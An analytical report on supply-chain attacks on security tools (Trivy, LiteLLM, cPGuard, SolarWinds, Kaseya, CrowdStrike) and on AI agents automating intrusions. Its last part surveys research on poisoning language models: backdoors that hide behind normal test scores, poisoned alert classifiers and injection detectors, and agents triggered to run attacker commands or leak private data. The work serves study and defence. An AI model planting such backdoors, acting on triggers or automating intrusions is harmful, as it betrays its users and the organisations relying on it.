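The first two pieces of evidence would also fit a different theft of a cloud key on the same day. The third is the strongest because it places the malicious code inside the Commission's systems at the right time. CERT-EU does not cite a record of Trivy sending out the key, so the case is circumstantial, but other explanations have little support.

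The attackers took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, or 340 gigabytes uncompressed. The data relates to as many as 71 clients of the web hosting service, of which 42 are within the Commission and at least 29 are other EU bodies. Those other bodies did not have to run Trivy themselves to be affected, because the operator of the service they used ran it.

On 28 March ShinyHunters, a group that extorts money by threatening to publish stolen data, put the whole set online. It included names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most were automatic notifications with little content, but some were replies to messages from the public and may contain what people had written.

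The stolen key had management rights that might have let the attackers into other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that they had used it this way. The attackers also did not alter any websites or take them offline. Aqua Security had removed the malicious Trivy versions by 20 March, but the Commission's first alert came four days later. In the meantime, the attackers were using a valid key and no longer needed Trivy.

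### KICS, LiteLLM and the rest of the campaign

On 23 March the campaign reached another security scanner, KICS, which checks the files that programmers write to configure cloud systems. Aqua Security describes KICS as its own product, apparently by mistake. Microsoft attributes the scanner to Checkmarx, a different security company, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* also lists the affected KICS component under Checkmarx. The error could lead readers to count the two companies as one breached vendor.

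A day later the attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to compromise LiteLLM, a free library that connects software to AI models from many companies. The two malicious releases were available for only about 40 minutes. In one, the malicious code ran when a program loaded a particular part of LiteLLM. In the other, according to Microsoft, it ran every time Python started on the computer, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. The code again searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets.

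Attackers used credentials taken through a security scanner to publish under the name of LiteLLM, a library that is not itself a security tool, and so exposed its users. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), an update for the SANS Institute, reports that LiteLLM resumed releases after an audit by the incident-response company Mandiant. It also names the AI company Mercor as the campaign's first confirmed victim.

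According to Microsoft, the campaign could keep growing because the malware looked for the tokens that programmers use to publish packages. With such a token, the attackers could download a legitimate package, add their code and publish it as the next version, which would then steal its users' tokens. Singapore's list includes packages from several unrelated publishers, and in late April Microsoft also reported the compromise of the password manager Bitwarden's command-line tool, along with further malicious KICS images.

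Hartman reports Mandiant's figure of more than 1,000 affected environments in online business software. In its advisory *TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack*, NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, asks organisations to report any signs of compromise so that it can track the extent of the attack, but an organisation whose scan finished normally might never have looked for them.

### cPGuard and the free trial

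cPGuard protects Linux web servers with a firewall, a malware scanner and defences against password guessing. Its maker, OPSSHIELD, sells it mainly to companies that host other people's websites. It runs as root, the Linux account with full control of the machine.

OPSSHIELD has published two notices about the attack of November 2026. The second contains a timeline, which Duggan (2026), in *cPGuard's Own Update Channel Shipped a Root Backdoor to About 2,950 Servers*, sets out in some detail. All times are UTC:

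1. At 15:38 on 1 November the attacker began probing OPSSHIELD's billing website.
2. At 16:34 the attacker registered as a customer under a false identity and ordered a free trial of cPGuard.
3. At 21:17 the attacker installed the trial on a server of their own, to study how the product communicates with OPSSHIELD's licensing system. cPGuard flagged and banned them twice in the following 35 minutes.
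4. By 22:58 the attacker could run commands on OPSSHIELD's billing and licensing server.
5. Between 02:04 and 02:09 on 2 November the attacker used a stolen access key to upload a fake update to the storage from which customers' servers fetch new versions.
6. At 02:08 customers' servers began to install it.

The preparation took about ten and a half hours. Anyone could have ordered the same trial, and a vendor that offers trials has to let strangers study its product. The more serious weakness was that an intruder could get from the billing website to a key for the update storage. OPSSHIELD has not established exactly how the attacker gained control of the billing server or obtained the key, but it has found and closed two possible ways into the server.

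OPSSHIELD attributes the speed to AI, arguing that attackers now use AI tools to find weak points and write custom programs in hours instead of weeks (Zorz, 2026, *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*). This is plausible, but the only evidence OPSSHIELD offers is the speed itself. A skilled person could also have done this in ten hours, and a breached vendor has some reason to emphasise how capable the attacker was.

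The fake update was a short script that ran as root on about 2,950 servers. Heaton (2026), in *The tool guarding your web server let the attacker in*, relays the exact figure that OPSSHIELD gave BleepingComputer, which is 2,946. The script copied the following:

- the file of password hashes (scrambled versions of the passwords) for every account on the server
- the root account's SSH files, which control logins between servers
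- the main database password, where there was one
- the history of commands that an administrator had typed, which often includes passwords
- on a small number of servers, keys to cloud storage

It also left a hidden way to run commands as root. One hosting server often holds many websites, so probably well over 2,950 businesses depended on these machines.

The script sent the stolen files to OPSSHIELD's own licensing server, where the attacker controlled an account and could collect them later. cPGuard routinely contacts its maker, so the traffic would have looked normal. Alum (2026) points out in *cPGuard Update Hijack* that a firewall rule that trusts the vendor's servers would not have flagged it.

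This arrangement may also have limited the theft. OPSSHIELD estimated that the attacker had retrieved 32 files from the licensing server, each from a different customer server, or about one in 92 of the affected servers, according to The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026). The count is preliminary and covers only the files that OPSSHIELD knows the attacker took. The attacker also copied three of the company's cloud servers and the records of about 7,900 billing accounts. Customers cannot safely assume that their passwords were not stolen.

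The length of the exposure window is uncertain. The second notice gives installation times from 02:08 to 03:20, a little over 70 minutes. OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026), the first notice, says the company detected the attack within 12 hours, and its example entries from a customer's update log show malicious versions arriving from 02:46 to 12:46. A time zone difference would not explain the discrepancy, because it would shift all the entries equally. The shorter figure comes from the later and more detailed notice and is probably the better one for the main wave of installations. Administrators would still be taking a risk if they ruled out an infection because their server updated later, at 05:00 for example.

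OPSSHIELD released a clean version that removes the hidden root access, then another that removes a scheduled task the first had missed. Neither version protects credentials that were already stolen, so customers had to change every password and key the script could have copied and remove the old keys from any other server that accepted them. OPSSHIELD did not recommend routinely rebuilding affected servers, but it said a rebuild might be right for customers who could not confirm that a server was clean.

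### What the attacks have in common

In all three cases, the attackers needed the ability to publish, not a vulnerability in the security product or prior access to a customer. They got it through access to a server's configuration at MicroWorld, credentials that Aqua Security had meant to replace, and a storage key at OPSSHIELD. Customers' own systems then ran what the attackers published, with the privileges customers had already given the product.

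The attackers also used each product's normal behaviour as cover. eScan displayed a recent update date, Trivy completed its scan, and cPGuard sent data to its maker. Customers usually judge a security tool by signs like these, so a scanner that steals their passwords and then works correctly gives them no reason to investigate.

Aqua Security's paying customers seem to have been unaffected. The company builds its commercial product outside GitHub, with separate pipelines, credentials and signing systems, and adds new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review, so the malicious release never got in. On 1 April, with its investigation nearly finished, the company still had no indication that the commercial product was affected. This is the vendor's own assessment, and the attackers did reach some of its internal repositories. But the explanation is specific, and the delay alone would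 have kept out a release that was available for less than four hours.

| Attack | Entry point | Exposure window | Known reach | Means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eScan, January 2026 | Configuration of a regional update server; how the attackers got there is unknown | About 2 hours | Hundreds of machines seen by Kaspersky; no total from the vendor | Disputed between the vendor's monitoring and Morphisec |
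| Trivy, March 2026 | Access token taken from a pipeline, then credentials that the vendor had failed to replace | From 3 hours 20 minutes to nearly 12 hours on 19–20 March; further images on 22 March | More than 1,000 environments across the wider campaign, by Mandiant's count | Trivy's own team, about 3 hours after the attack began |
| cPGuard, November 2026 | Billing server, then a stolen key to update storage | About 70 minutes in the later notice; possibly longer | About 2,950 servers | The vendor, within 12 hours |

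## What decides how many customers are harmed?

The SolarWinds attackers had a way into as many as 18,000 networks and used it in about a hundred. The cPGuard attacker ran code on about 2,950 servers and, by the vendor's early count, collected files from 32. A short calculation helps to show where such gaps come from:

customers harmed = *N* × *i* × *p*

Here *N* is the number of customers who use the product, *i* is the share of them who install the malicious version during the exposure window, and *p* is the share of those whom the attacker then pursues. For SolarWinds' Orion:

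33,000 × 0.55 × 0.006 ≈ 109

This agrees with the White House's total of about 100 companies and 9 agencies, but it could hardly do otherwise, since the 0.006 comes from dividing that total by the number of customers who may have installed the update. The calculation predicts nothing by itself. Its use is in changing one factor while leaving the others alone, and for SolarWinds the interesting one is *p*:

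| Share pursued (*p*) | Customers harmed |
|---|---|
| 0.006 (what happened) | 109 |
| 0.05 | about 900 |
| 0.25 | about 4,500 |
| 1 | about 18,000 |

To reach the outcome in the last row, the attackers would have needed far more people or a fully automated attack. They would not have had to breach SolarWinds again, because customers already had the backdoor.

The 0.55 is an upper limit, because SolarWinds counted downloads and some customers never installed the file. If only half of the customers who downloaded it installed it, *i* falls to 0.275 and *p* rises to 0.012. The product, the number of customers harmed, is still 109, but the number who could have been harmed, in the last row, drops to about 9,000.

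### NotPetya and the customers' neighbours

In the 2017 NotPetya attack, according to NetSec.News, the attackers added a backdoor to the Ukrainian accounting program M.E.Doc and used it to install a wiper, malware that destroys data, on customers' systems. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the files back.

The program also spread by itself. It gathered passwords from an infected computer, tried them on the other machines it could reach, and exploited Windows flaws that some organisations had not yet patched. In the calculation, *p* was 1 because the code did the damage without anyone working on individual victims.

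The product of the three factors underestimates the total here because the malware spread beyond M.E.Doc's customers. Microsoft reported at the time that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine had encountered NotPetya and that it had appeared in 64 other countries, where few firms had reason to use Ukrainian tax software. A multinational with the program on one computer in its Kyiv office could lose machines on other continents. The product therefore needs a fourth factor, *s*, for the number of organisations the attack reaches through each customer it hits. The maker of M.E.Doc at first denied that its updates had spread the malware, so its account does little to explain the scale.

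Destroying everything at once also ended the attackers' access, because every victim knew within hours. A spy service would rarely accept that loss, but it doesn't matter to an attacker who wants disruption.

### Kaseya and the customers' customers

Kaseya makes VSA, a program that IT teams use to manage many computers remotely. Many of its buyers are managed service providers, which look after the computers of smaller firms. On 2 July 2021, the criminal gang REvil took control of some VSA servers and used them to send ransomware to the computers they managed.

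According to Kaseya's incident report, which TechTarget quotes, the attackers used previously unknown flaws in VSA to bypass the login on servers that customers ran themselves. They then deployed the ransomware through the product's standard functions. Kaseya found no evidence that anyone had modified its code. The service companies were therefore attacked through a flawed product, but for their clients this was a supply-chain compromise, because the ransomware came from the company they paid to keep their computers running.

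Cisco Talos (2021), the research team of the network company Cisco, notes that a Dutch institute had already reported one of the flaws to Kaseya, and that the institute and Kaseya were still working through the disclosure process when the attack began.

Kaseya said the attackers had breached about 50 of its more than 35,000 customers, while Vumetric's *Kaseya* (2021) also gives a later figure of roughly 60. About 35 of the original 50 were service companies, as Gately (2021), in *Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'*, reports. Through them the ransomware reached between 800 and 1,500 businesses, out of the 800,000 to 1,000,000 that Kaseya's customers serve, by the company's estimate in The Star's *Number of victims in major ransomware attack still unclear* (2021). Taking the upper figures, each breached customer exposed 25 other businesses on average:

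60 × 25 = 1,500

Kaseya called the impact limited. According to Gately, it said less than 0.01 per cent of its customers were affected, although 50 out of 35,000 customers is about 0.14 per cent.

Security experts suspected that the count of 1,500 was too low, and a vendor has reason to understate the damage. REvil, which had reason to exaggerate because it was demanding a ransom, claimed more than a million infected devices. That figure is hard to believe. Gately describes the typical clients as firms with fewer than 30 employees, and 1,500 firms of that size would have about 45,000 computers. A few large victims would raise the total, but not to a million.

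The number of victims seems to have stayed down because Kaseya shut off access to VSA within an hour of the first warnings and because the attackers had to break into customers' servers one by one. Kaseya also found no sign that the attack had touched customers who used the version it hosted. A breached update channel would have delivered the ransomware to everyone who updated, and the upper limit would have been much closer to the million businesses at the end of the chain.

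### CrowdStrike and the speed of an update

The crash that CrowdStrike caused on 19 July 2024 shows how fast a privileged security product can change a very large number of machines, though it provides no evidence about *p* because there was no attacker. The company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, which is more than 100,000 for each of the 78 minutes it was available. Machines that were switched off, or that connected after 05:27, were not affected.

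CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a detection template introduced in February, which defined 21 input fields, and the program on customers' machines, which supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every file that used the template accepted anything in the twenty-first field, so the program never tried to read a value there. One of the two detection rules added on 19 July required a comparison with the missing value. The program read past the end of its list, and because it was running in the kernel, the error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it was written on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

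CrowdStrike's account also explains why the file reached so many machines at once. The company releases new versions of its program in stages, and customers may choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to the small files of detection rules that tell the program what suspicious behaviour to look for, because they are meant to respond quickly to new threats. A customer that had put off the latest version could therefore receive the faulty file at the same time as everyone else. Afterwards CrowdStrike began sending these files to a few machines first and let customers control when they arrive.

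A short exposure window gives little protection when updates are automatic. The main wave of the cPGuard attack also lasted a little over an hour, and the difference between 2,950 servers and 8.5 million devices comes largely from *N*. An attacker would probably get longer than 78 minutes, because crashing computers attract attention at once. The backdoored versions of Orion were available for almost nine months.

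### Why intrusion by hand kept the numbers small

The SolarWinds attackers had little interest in most Orion customers, and they were also limited by labour and the need for secrecy.

The labour alone would have prevented the SolarWinds intruders from pursuing every affected customer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. Evaluators estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At that rate, 18,000 networks would take one expert 360,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work. This estimate is low because The Last Ones is small and weakly defended, and the SolarWinds intruders often stayed in a network for months.

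An attacker's risk of being discovered grows quickly with the number of victims. Suppose, for illustration, that each intrusion has a 1 per cent chance of being noticed and that one discovery ends the operation. The chance of staying hidden across *n* intrusions is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about one in three for 109 victims and effectively zero for 18,000.

### What AI agents change

AI agents that can break into networks on their own remove most of the labour. AISI published the most relevant evidence on 1 December 2026, from a harder test network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy has no weak route in that the designers left on purpose. The models had one goal, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and received no human help.

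*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models reached the goal in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

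AISI spent five months building the network and expected it to remain a challenge for much longer. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive expressing surprise that the models solved it on first use.

Some of the test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit such work in the public versions. The network ran automatic protection software, but no security team was watching or responding. It was small, with no cloud services or real users, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal services directly, when they should have had to break through to them.

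That mistake makes the test a weaker measure of breaking in from outside but a more realistic measure of follow-on intrusion. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models in effect started from "assumed compromise", as though an attacker already had a foothold. A malicious update gives an attacker that foothold, and a tampered security product would usually give more access than the models had. The models began without any login to the company's systems, whereas cPGuard's malicious script ran with full control of each server.

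A more serious limit is that the test had no defenders. FireEye caught the SolarWinds intruders because its staff called an employee about a second phone. Nobody in Zero Energy could have made that call, so the test does not measure whether the models would have escaped notice.

If the costs carried over to real networks, pursuing all 18,000 SolarWinds customers at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost about $3 million, and a thousand copies working in parallel would finish in under two weeks. This estimate is rough because some runs cost more than the median, many real networks are larger, and an attacker would need a model without working safeguards. But the true cost would have to be ten times higher before it was unusual for a government, and a criminal gang could pursue a few hundred well-chosen victims for less than the price of a car.

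Getting a model without safeguards is easier. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed The Last Ones, and anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, where no provider can monitor its use. Its result is weaker than AISI's and was on an easier network. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attackers already use cheap open models and illegal resellers of commercial ones. The agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. These attacks are fast, search exhaustively and are cheap to run at scale, but so far they exploit only familiar weaknesses.

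There is also evidence that *p* will not simply go to 1. The NCSC describes current attack tools as noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may not be. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, found that the model succeeded in every network-attack exercise but in only 52 per cent of the exercises that required it to evade detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also did not break fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the Zero Energy result, because that network is hardened but has no defenders and has some protections turned off.

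NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups and unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. A spy service with thousands of AI agents would still have little use for a dentist's records, and would still need to keep its operation secret. An extortion gang has reason to try an automated attack on almost any victim, and was limited mainly by labour, so AI could let it harm many more customers.

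Speed could also weaken the need for secrecy. In the illustration above, one discovery ended the operation. That risk was a problem for SolarWinds' attackers because they needed months at each victim, and thousands of victims would have had months to notice them. If agents finished most intrusions within a day, a warning from the first victim to notice would come too late for many of the others. How much this matters depends on how fast defenders can share a warning and act on it. In 2021, Mandia asked Congress for quicker sharing of this kind of evidence.

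### What the product leaves out

The product weights all customers equally, but harm also depends on which customers are affected. CrowdStrike's faulty file affected less than 1 per cent of Windows machines, but Microsoft attributed the wide economic damage to the use of CrowdStrike's software by enterprises that run many critical services. The hundred organisations that the SolarWinds attackers pursued included the US Treasury. An attacker who picks victims by value does much more harm than one who breaks into the same number at random. The Kaseya attack hit mostly small firms, but it also shut Coop supermarkets in Sweden, according to the references in *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack (2021)*, an entry from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre.

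A count of harmed customers also leaves out timing. It is far worse for 8.5 million machines to fail in one morning than over ten years, but the count is the same. Airlines can normally cope with a few broken computers because the rest still work. After the CrowdStrike crash, United Airlines was still warning of delays the next day, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*. Simultaneous failures also make repair harder. A service company can restore one client's systems in a bad week, but the Kaseya attack left some companies with dozens of clients to restore at once.

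Finally, the product ignores the cost of recovery, including the cost to customers whom the attacker never pursued. If *L* is the loss to a customer whom the attacker pursues, and *R* is what it costs any other customer who installed the malicious version to check its systems and clean up, then:

total cost = *N* × *i* × [*p* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *R*]

For SolarWinds, the total cost is 109 × *L* plus about 18,000 × *R*, where *L* is the loss to each pursued organisation and *R* is what an ordinary customer spent on checking. The pursued organisations bore most of that cost only if each lost more than about 165 times *R*, which is quite possible for the Treasury but less obvious for some of the others. If automation raised *p*, the share of customers pursued, total losses would grow and total spending on checking would shrink.

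Withdrawing a bad update can be much quicker than undoing its effects. CrowdStrike replaced its faulty file in 78 minutes, but someone often had to start a crashed machine in a special mode and delete the old file. The company reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. Customers could tell which machines to repair because those machines would not start. After a compromise that causes no visible fault, customers also have to check the machines that seem to be working.

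## Can a defensive AI model be poisoned through its training data?

In the earlier cases, attackers got in through a vendor's machines, accounts or flaws. They can also compromise an AI model through its training data, because the model learns its behaviour from examples, most of them written by strangers. Data poisoning means planting examples in that data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. The usual aim is a backdoor, which in a model is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, as with the intrusion detector that ignores marked network traffic.

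### How a model learns a trigger

A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage of text. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more likely. It repeats this billions of times without checking who wrote each passage or whether it is true.

An attacker could plant a few hundred documents in which an odd phrase always comes before the same kind of text. Because the phrase is such a good predictor of what follows, training strengthens the model's association between the two. Ordinary documents almost never contain the phrase, so they do little to weaken that association. This can happen in pretraining, when the model learns from a huge quantity of text, mostly from the web, or in fine-tuning, when a developer trains it on a much smaller set of examples for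 a particular job.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the attacker's goal as a rule with two cases:

output = the attacker's behaviour, if the trigger is in the input

output = normal behaviour, otherwise

The second case is why ordinary test scores can stay high. If *t* is the share of test questions that contain the trigger, *A* the model's accuracy without the trigger and *B* its accuracy with it, then:

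test score = (1 − *t*) × *A* + *t* × *B*

The testers don't know which trigger the attacker chose, so their questions normally don't contain it and the score measures only accuracy on ordinary questions. Even if one question in 10,000 contained the trigger, a model that got 95 per cent of ordinary questions right and every triggered question wrong would score 94.99 per cent.

The attacker still has to avoid damaging *A*, which is often possible. *PoisonForge* (2026), a set of poisoning tests on models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, found that poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

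### 250 documents

Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. This would be impractical for large models because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, including researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

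"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes an experiment on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models got proportionally more clean text, as is normal in development. Each training set also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

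The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Under the old assumption, an attacker would have needed about 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many, to poison the same model. Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text did not weaken the attack.

The pattern also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed.

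The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. An attacker targeting a security team would need a plausible wrong answer, because an analyst who saw nonsense in place of a verdict would look at the alert. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product, or whether more complex behaviours need more documents. When they continued pretraining one poisoned model on clean text, a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, slowly weakened.

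The largest model they trained was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way to steal data.

### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up two of the questions that Souly and colleagues had left open. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poison making up 0.1 per cent. They then trained the models, using only clean data, to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controls.

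The backdoor survived the clean training. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the trigger produced the malicious command on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. The poisoned agents scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never gave the command without the trigger.

The 92.7 per cent counts a prompt as a success if the agent gave the command at least once in 32 attempts. If *q* is the chance of success in one attempt, and is the same for every prompt, then:

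1 − (1 − *q*)³² = 0.927, so *q* ≈ 0.08

The agent would therefore obey about one time in twelve. If some prompts worked better than others, the average would be somewhat higher. Hu and colleagues argue that counting any success is reasonable because a widely used agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That reasoning fits an attacker who wants a way into a network, but an attacker who wants a detector to ignore an intrusion from start to finish would need it to fail almost every time.

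The choice of trigger made a large difference. The 92.7 per cent figure came from file locations that contained a particular company's name, including locations that never appeared in the poison. The figure was 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. A company's name is the more worrying trigger, because the company's own files would switch on the backdoor while the model behaved normally for everyone else. The SolarWinds attackers selected victims in a similar way, after SUNBURST reported each victim's network name.

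The strong result also took far more poison than 250 documents. One run used the rare trigger with 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005 per cent of the text, and succeeded on 1.4 per cent of prompts in 32 attempts. At that ratio, the 0.1 per cent used for the strong result is about 500,000 documents. The low-dose figures are noisy, because the 1.4 per cent comes from a single run and a run with twenty times as much poison did slightly worse.

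Planting documents on the web does not guarantee that they reach a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They simulated the comments on stored copies of web pages:

- 3.4 per cent of the pages had a comment section.
- 71.9 per cent of the comments survived when software extracted the text of the page.
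- 5.5 per cent of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text.

Multiplied together, these give about 0.13 per cent. To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The stronger attack, which needs 500,000 documents, would take nearly 400 million pages. An attacker who publishes their own pages could succeed with fewer, so these figures are not a minimum.

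Some developers also use AI to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims that favoured one company over another. To survive rewriting, poison has to read like an ordinary claim, and it is less certain how many such documents an attacker would need. This is another reason not to apply the 250-document result directly to commercial models.

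Researchers disagree about whether larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models, but Graf and colleagues found that clean instruction training removed more of the poison's effect as models grew from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. *PoisonForge* found no consistent relationship. The studies planted different behaviours, which may explain some of the difference. Extending any of these trends to models many times larger is a guess. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a collection of about 800 deliberately backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters, including some trained to misjudge what is safe, but it was built to test ways of finding triggers.

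### The alerts from Alice

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a shared defensive model. In its scenario, a security team at an organisation that runs critical infrastructure sorts alerts with a model on its own machines. The team then switches to a fine-tuned version because it scores better on a benchmark, without knowing that someone has poisoned it.

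To test this, Karlsen and Eilertsen wrote 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each gave a user's name and a short description, such as a suspicious program on a computer. For the poison they added about 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign, and kept another 100 for testing. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion, and compared three versions of each:

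| Model | Version | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama | Clean fine-tuning | 96% | 20% |
| Llama | Poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen | Not fine-tuned | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen | Clean fine-tuning | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen | Poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed all of Alice's malicious alerts, and both scored more than four times as high as the models they started from. A team that made only that comparison would have reason to adopt them. It would need clean versions to see that the poisoned models scored lower, by 13 points for Llama and 3 points for Qwen.

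The score of 82.7 per cent is also lower than a program would get by calling every alert benign. Because 85 per cent of the alerts were benign, that program would score about 85 per cent and catch no attacks.

The results suggest that the poisoned models may have called every alert benign. Before fine-tuning, Qwen called none of Alice's alerts benign and scored 17.3 per cent. If it called them all malicious, then 17.3 per cent of the test alerts were malicious, and a model that called everything benign would score 82.7 per cent. Both poisoned models scored exactly that, although they differ in size and maker. The training data could have caused this, because about 100 of its roughly 250 malicious alerts were labelled "benign".

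This is an inference from the scores, because Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught. If the models caught most of them, the experiment produced a selective backdoor, but if they caught none, it produced two useless classifiers, and any team that tested them with a known attack would notice.

The clean Qwen model already dismissed 71 per cent of Alice's alerts, so poisoning added only 29 percentage points, compared with 80 for Llama. The alerts were also short and identically structured, and Karlsen and Eilertsen say that real security logs are far more complex. Llama's result is better evidence than Qwen's that a small amount of mislabelled data can change how a model treats one user, but neither result shows that the model would still work for everyone else.

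The attacker in this scenario also has to control the labels. Intruders add to a security company's data whenever they set off an alert, but an analyst usually decides whether that alert was malicious. To plant the false label, the attacker would have to deceive the analyst, get into the labelling process, or publish a finished model that others download.

### A poisoned detector that still worked

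Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a similar defensive model and measured how well it caught ordinary attacks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model detects prompt injection, which is text that tries to trick an AI system into following an attacker's instructions. Lelle fine-tuned it on 546 examples from a public collection, plus a few attacks that contained a trigger and were labeled "benign".

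With 25 poisoned examples, the model let through every attack that contained the trigger. It still caught 91.7 per cent of attacks without the trigger, and its overall accuracy was 95.7 per cent, both the same as for a clean version. Karlsen and Eilertsen set out to show this selective failure. With 10 poisoned examples the trigger almost never worked, and between 15 and 24 its average success rate rose from about 31 to 94 per cent. A version with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples, and the success rate reached 58 per cent with only 5.

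The trigger was a reference to one internet standards document, but the model also let through attacks that cited other documents in the same series. An attacker would therefore not need to use the exact trigger phrase.

Lelle's test set had only 116 prompts, all from the same collection as the training data, so results might differ on real traffic. Still, the attacker needed far fewer than 250 examples, because a developer fine-tuning a model for one narrow task uses hundreds of examples rather than billions of words. A security company that adapts a general model to sort its own alerts does the same kind of training.

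Code review is vulnerable to the same attack. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) describes how a poisoned model could summarize unsafe code as harmless whenever the code contains the trigger.

### Agents that take actions

Three groups have fine-tuned poisoned agents, which can use their permissions against their users. The groups' results differ in ways that matter to an attacker.

Boisvert and colleagues, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, used poisoned training data to plant a backdoor in agents for customer service and web browsing. When triggered, the backdoor made an agent send a user's private information to an outside server. In the customer service tests, an agent trained on about 4,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, leaked the information in 97 per cent of tasks containing the trigger. With 80 poisoned examples the rate was 1 per cent, and with 40 it was zero.

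They also poisoned a model and then fine-tuned it on clean data, as a company might after downloading a model from a public site. The backdoor still worked more than 90 per cent of the time. When they instead rewarded the agent for completing tasks, it completed more of them, but the backdoor was as strong as before. The agent could leak data and still finish its task, so the reward did not discourage the leak.

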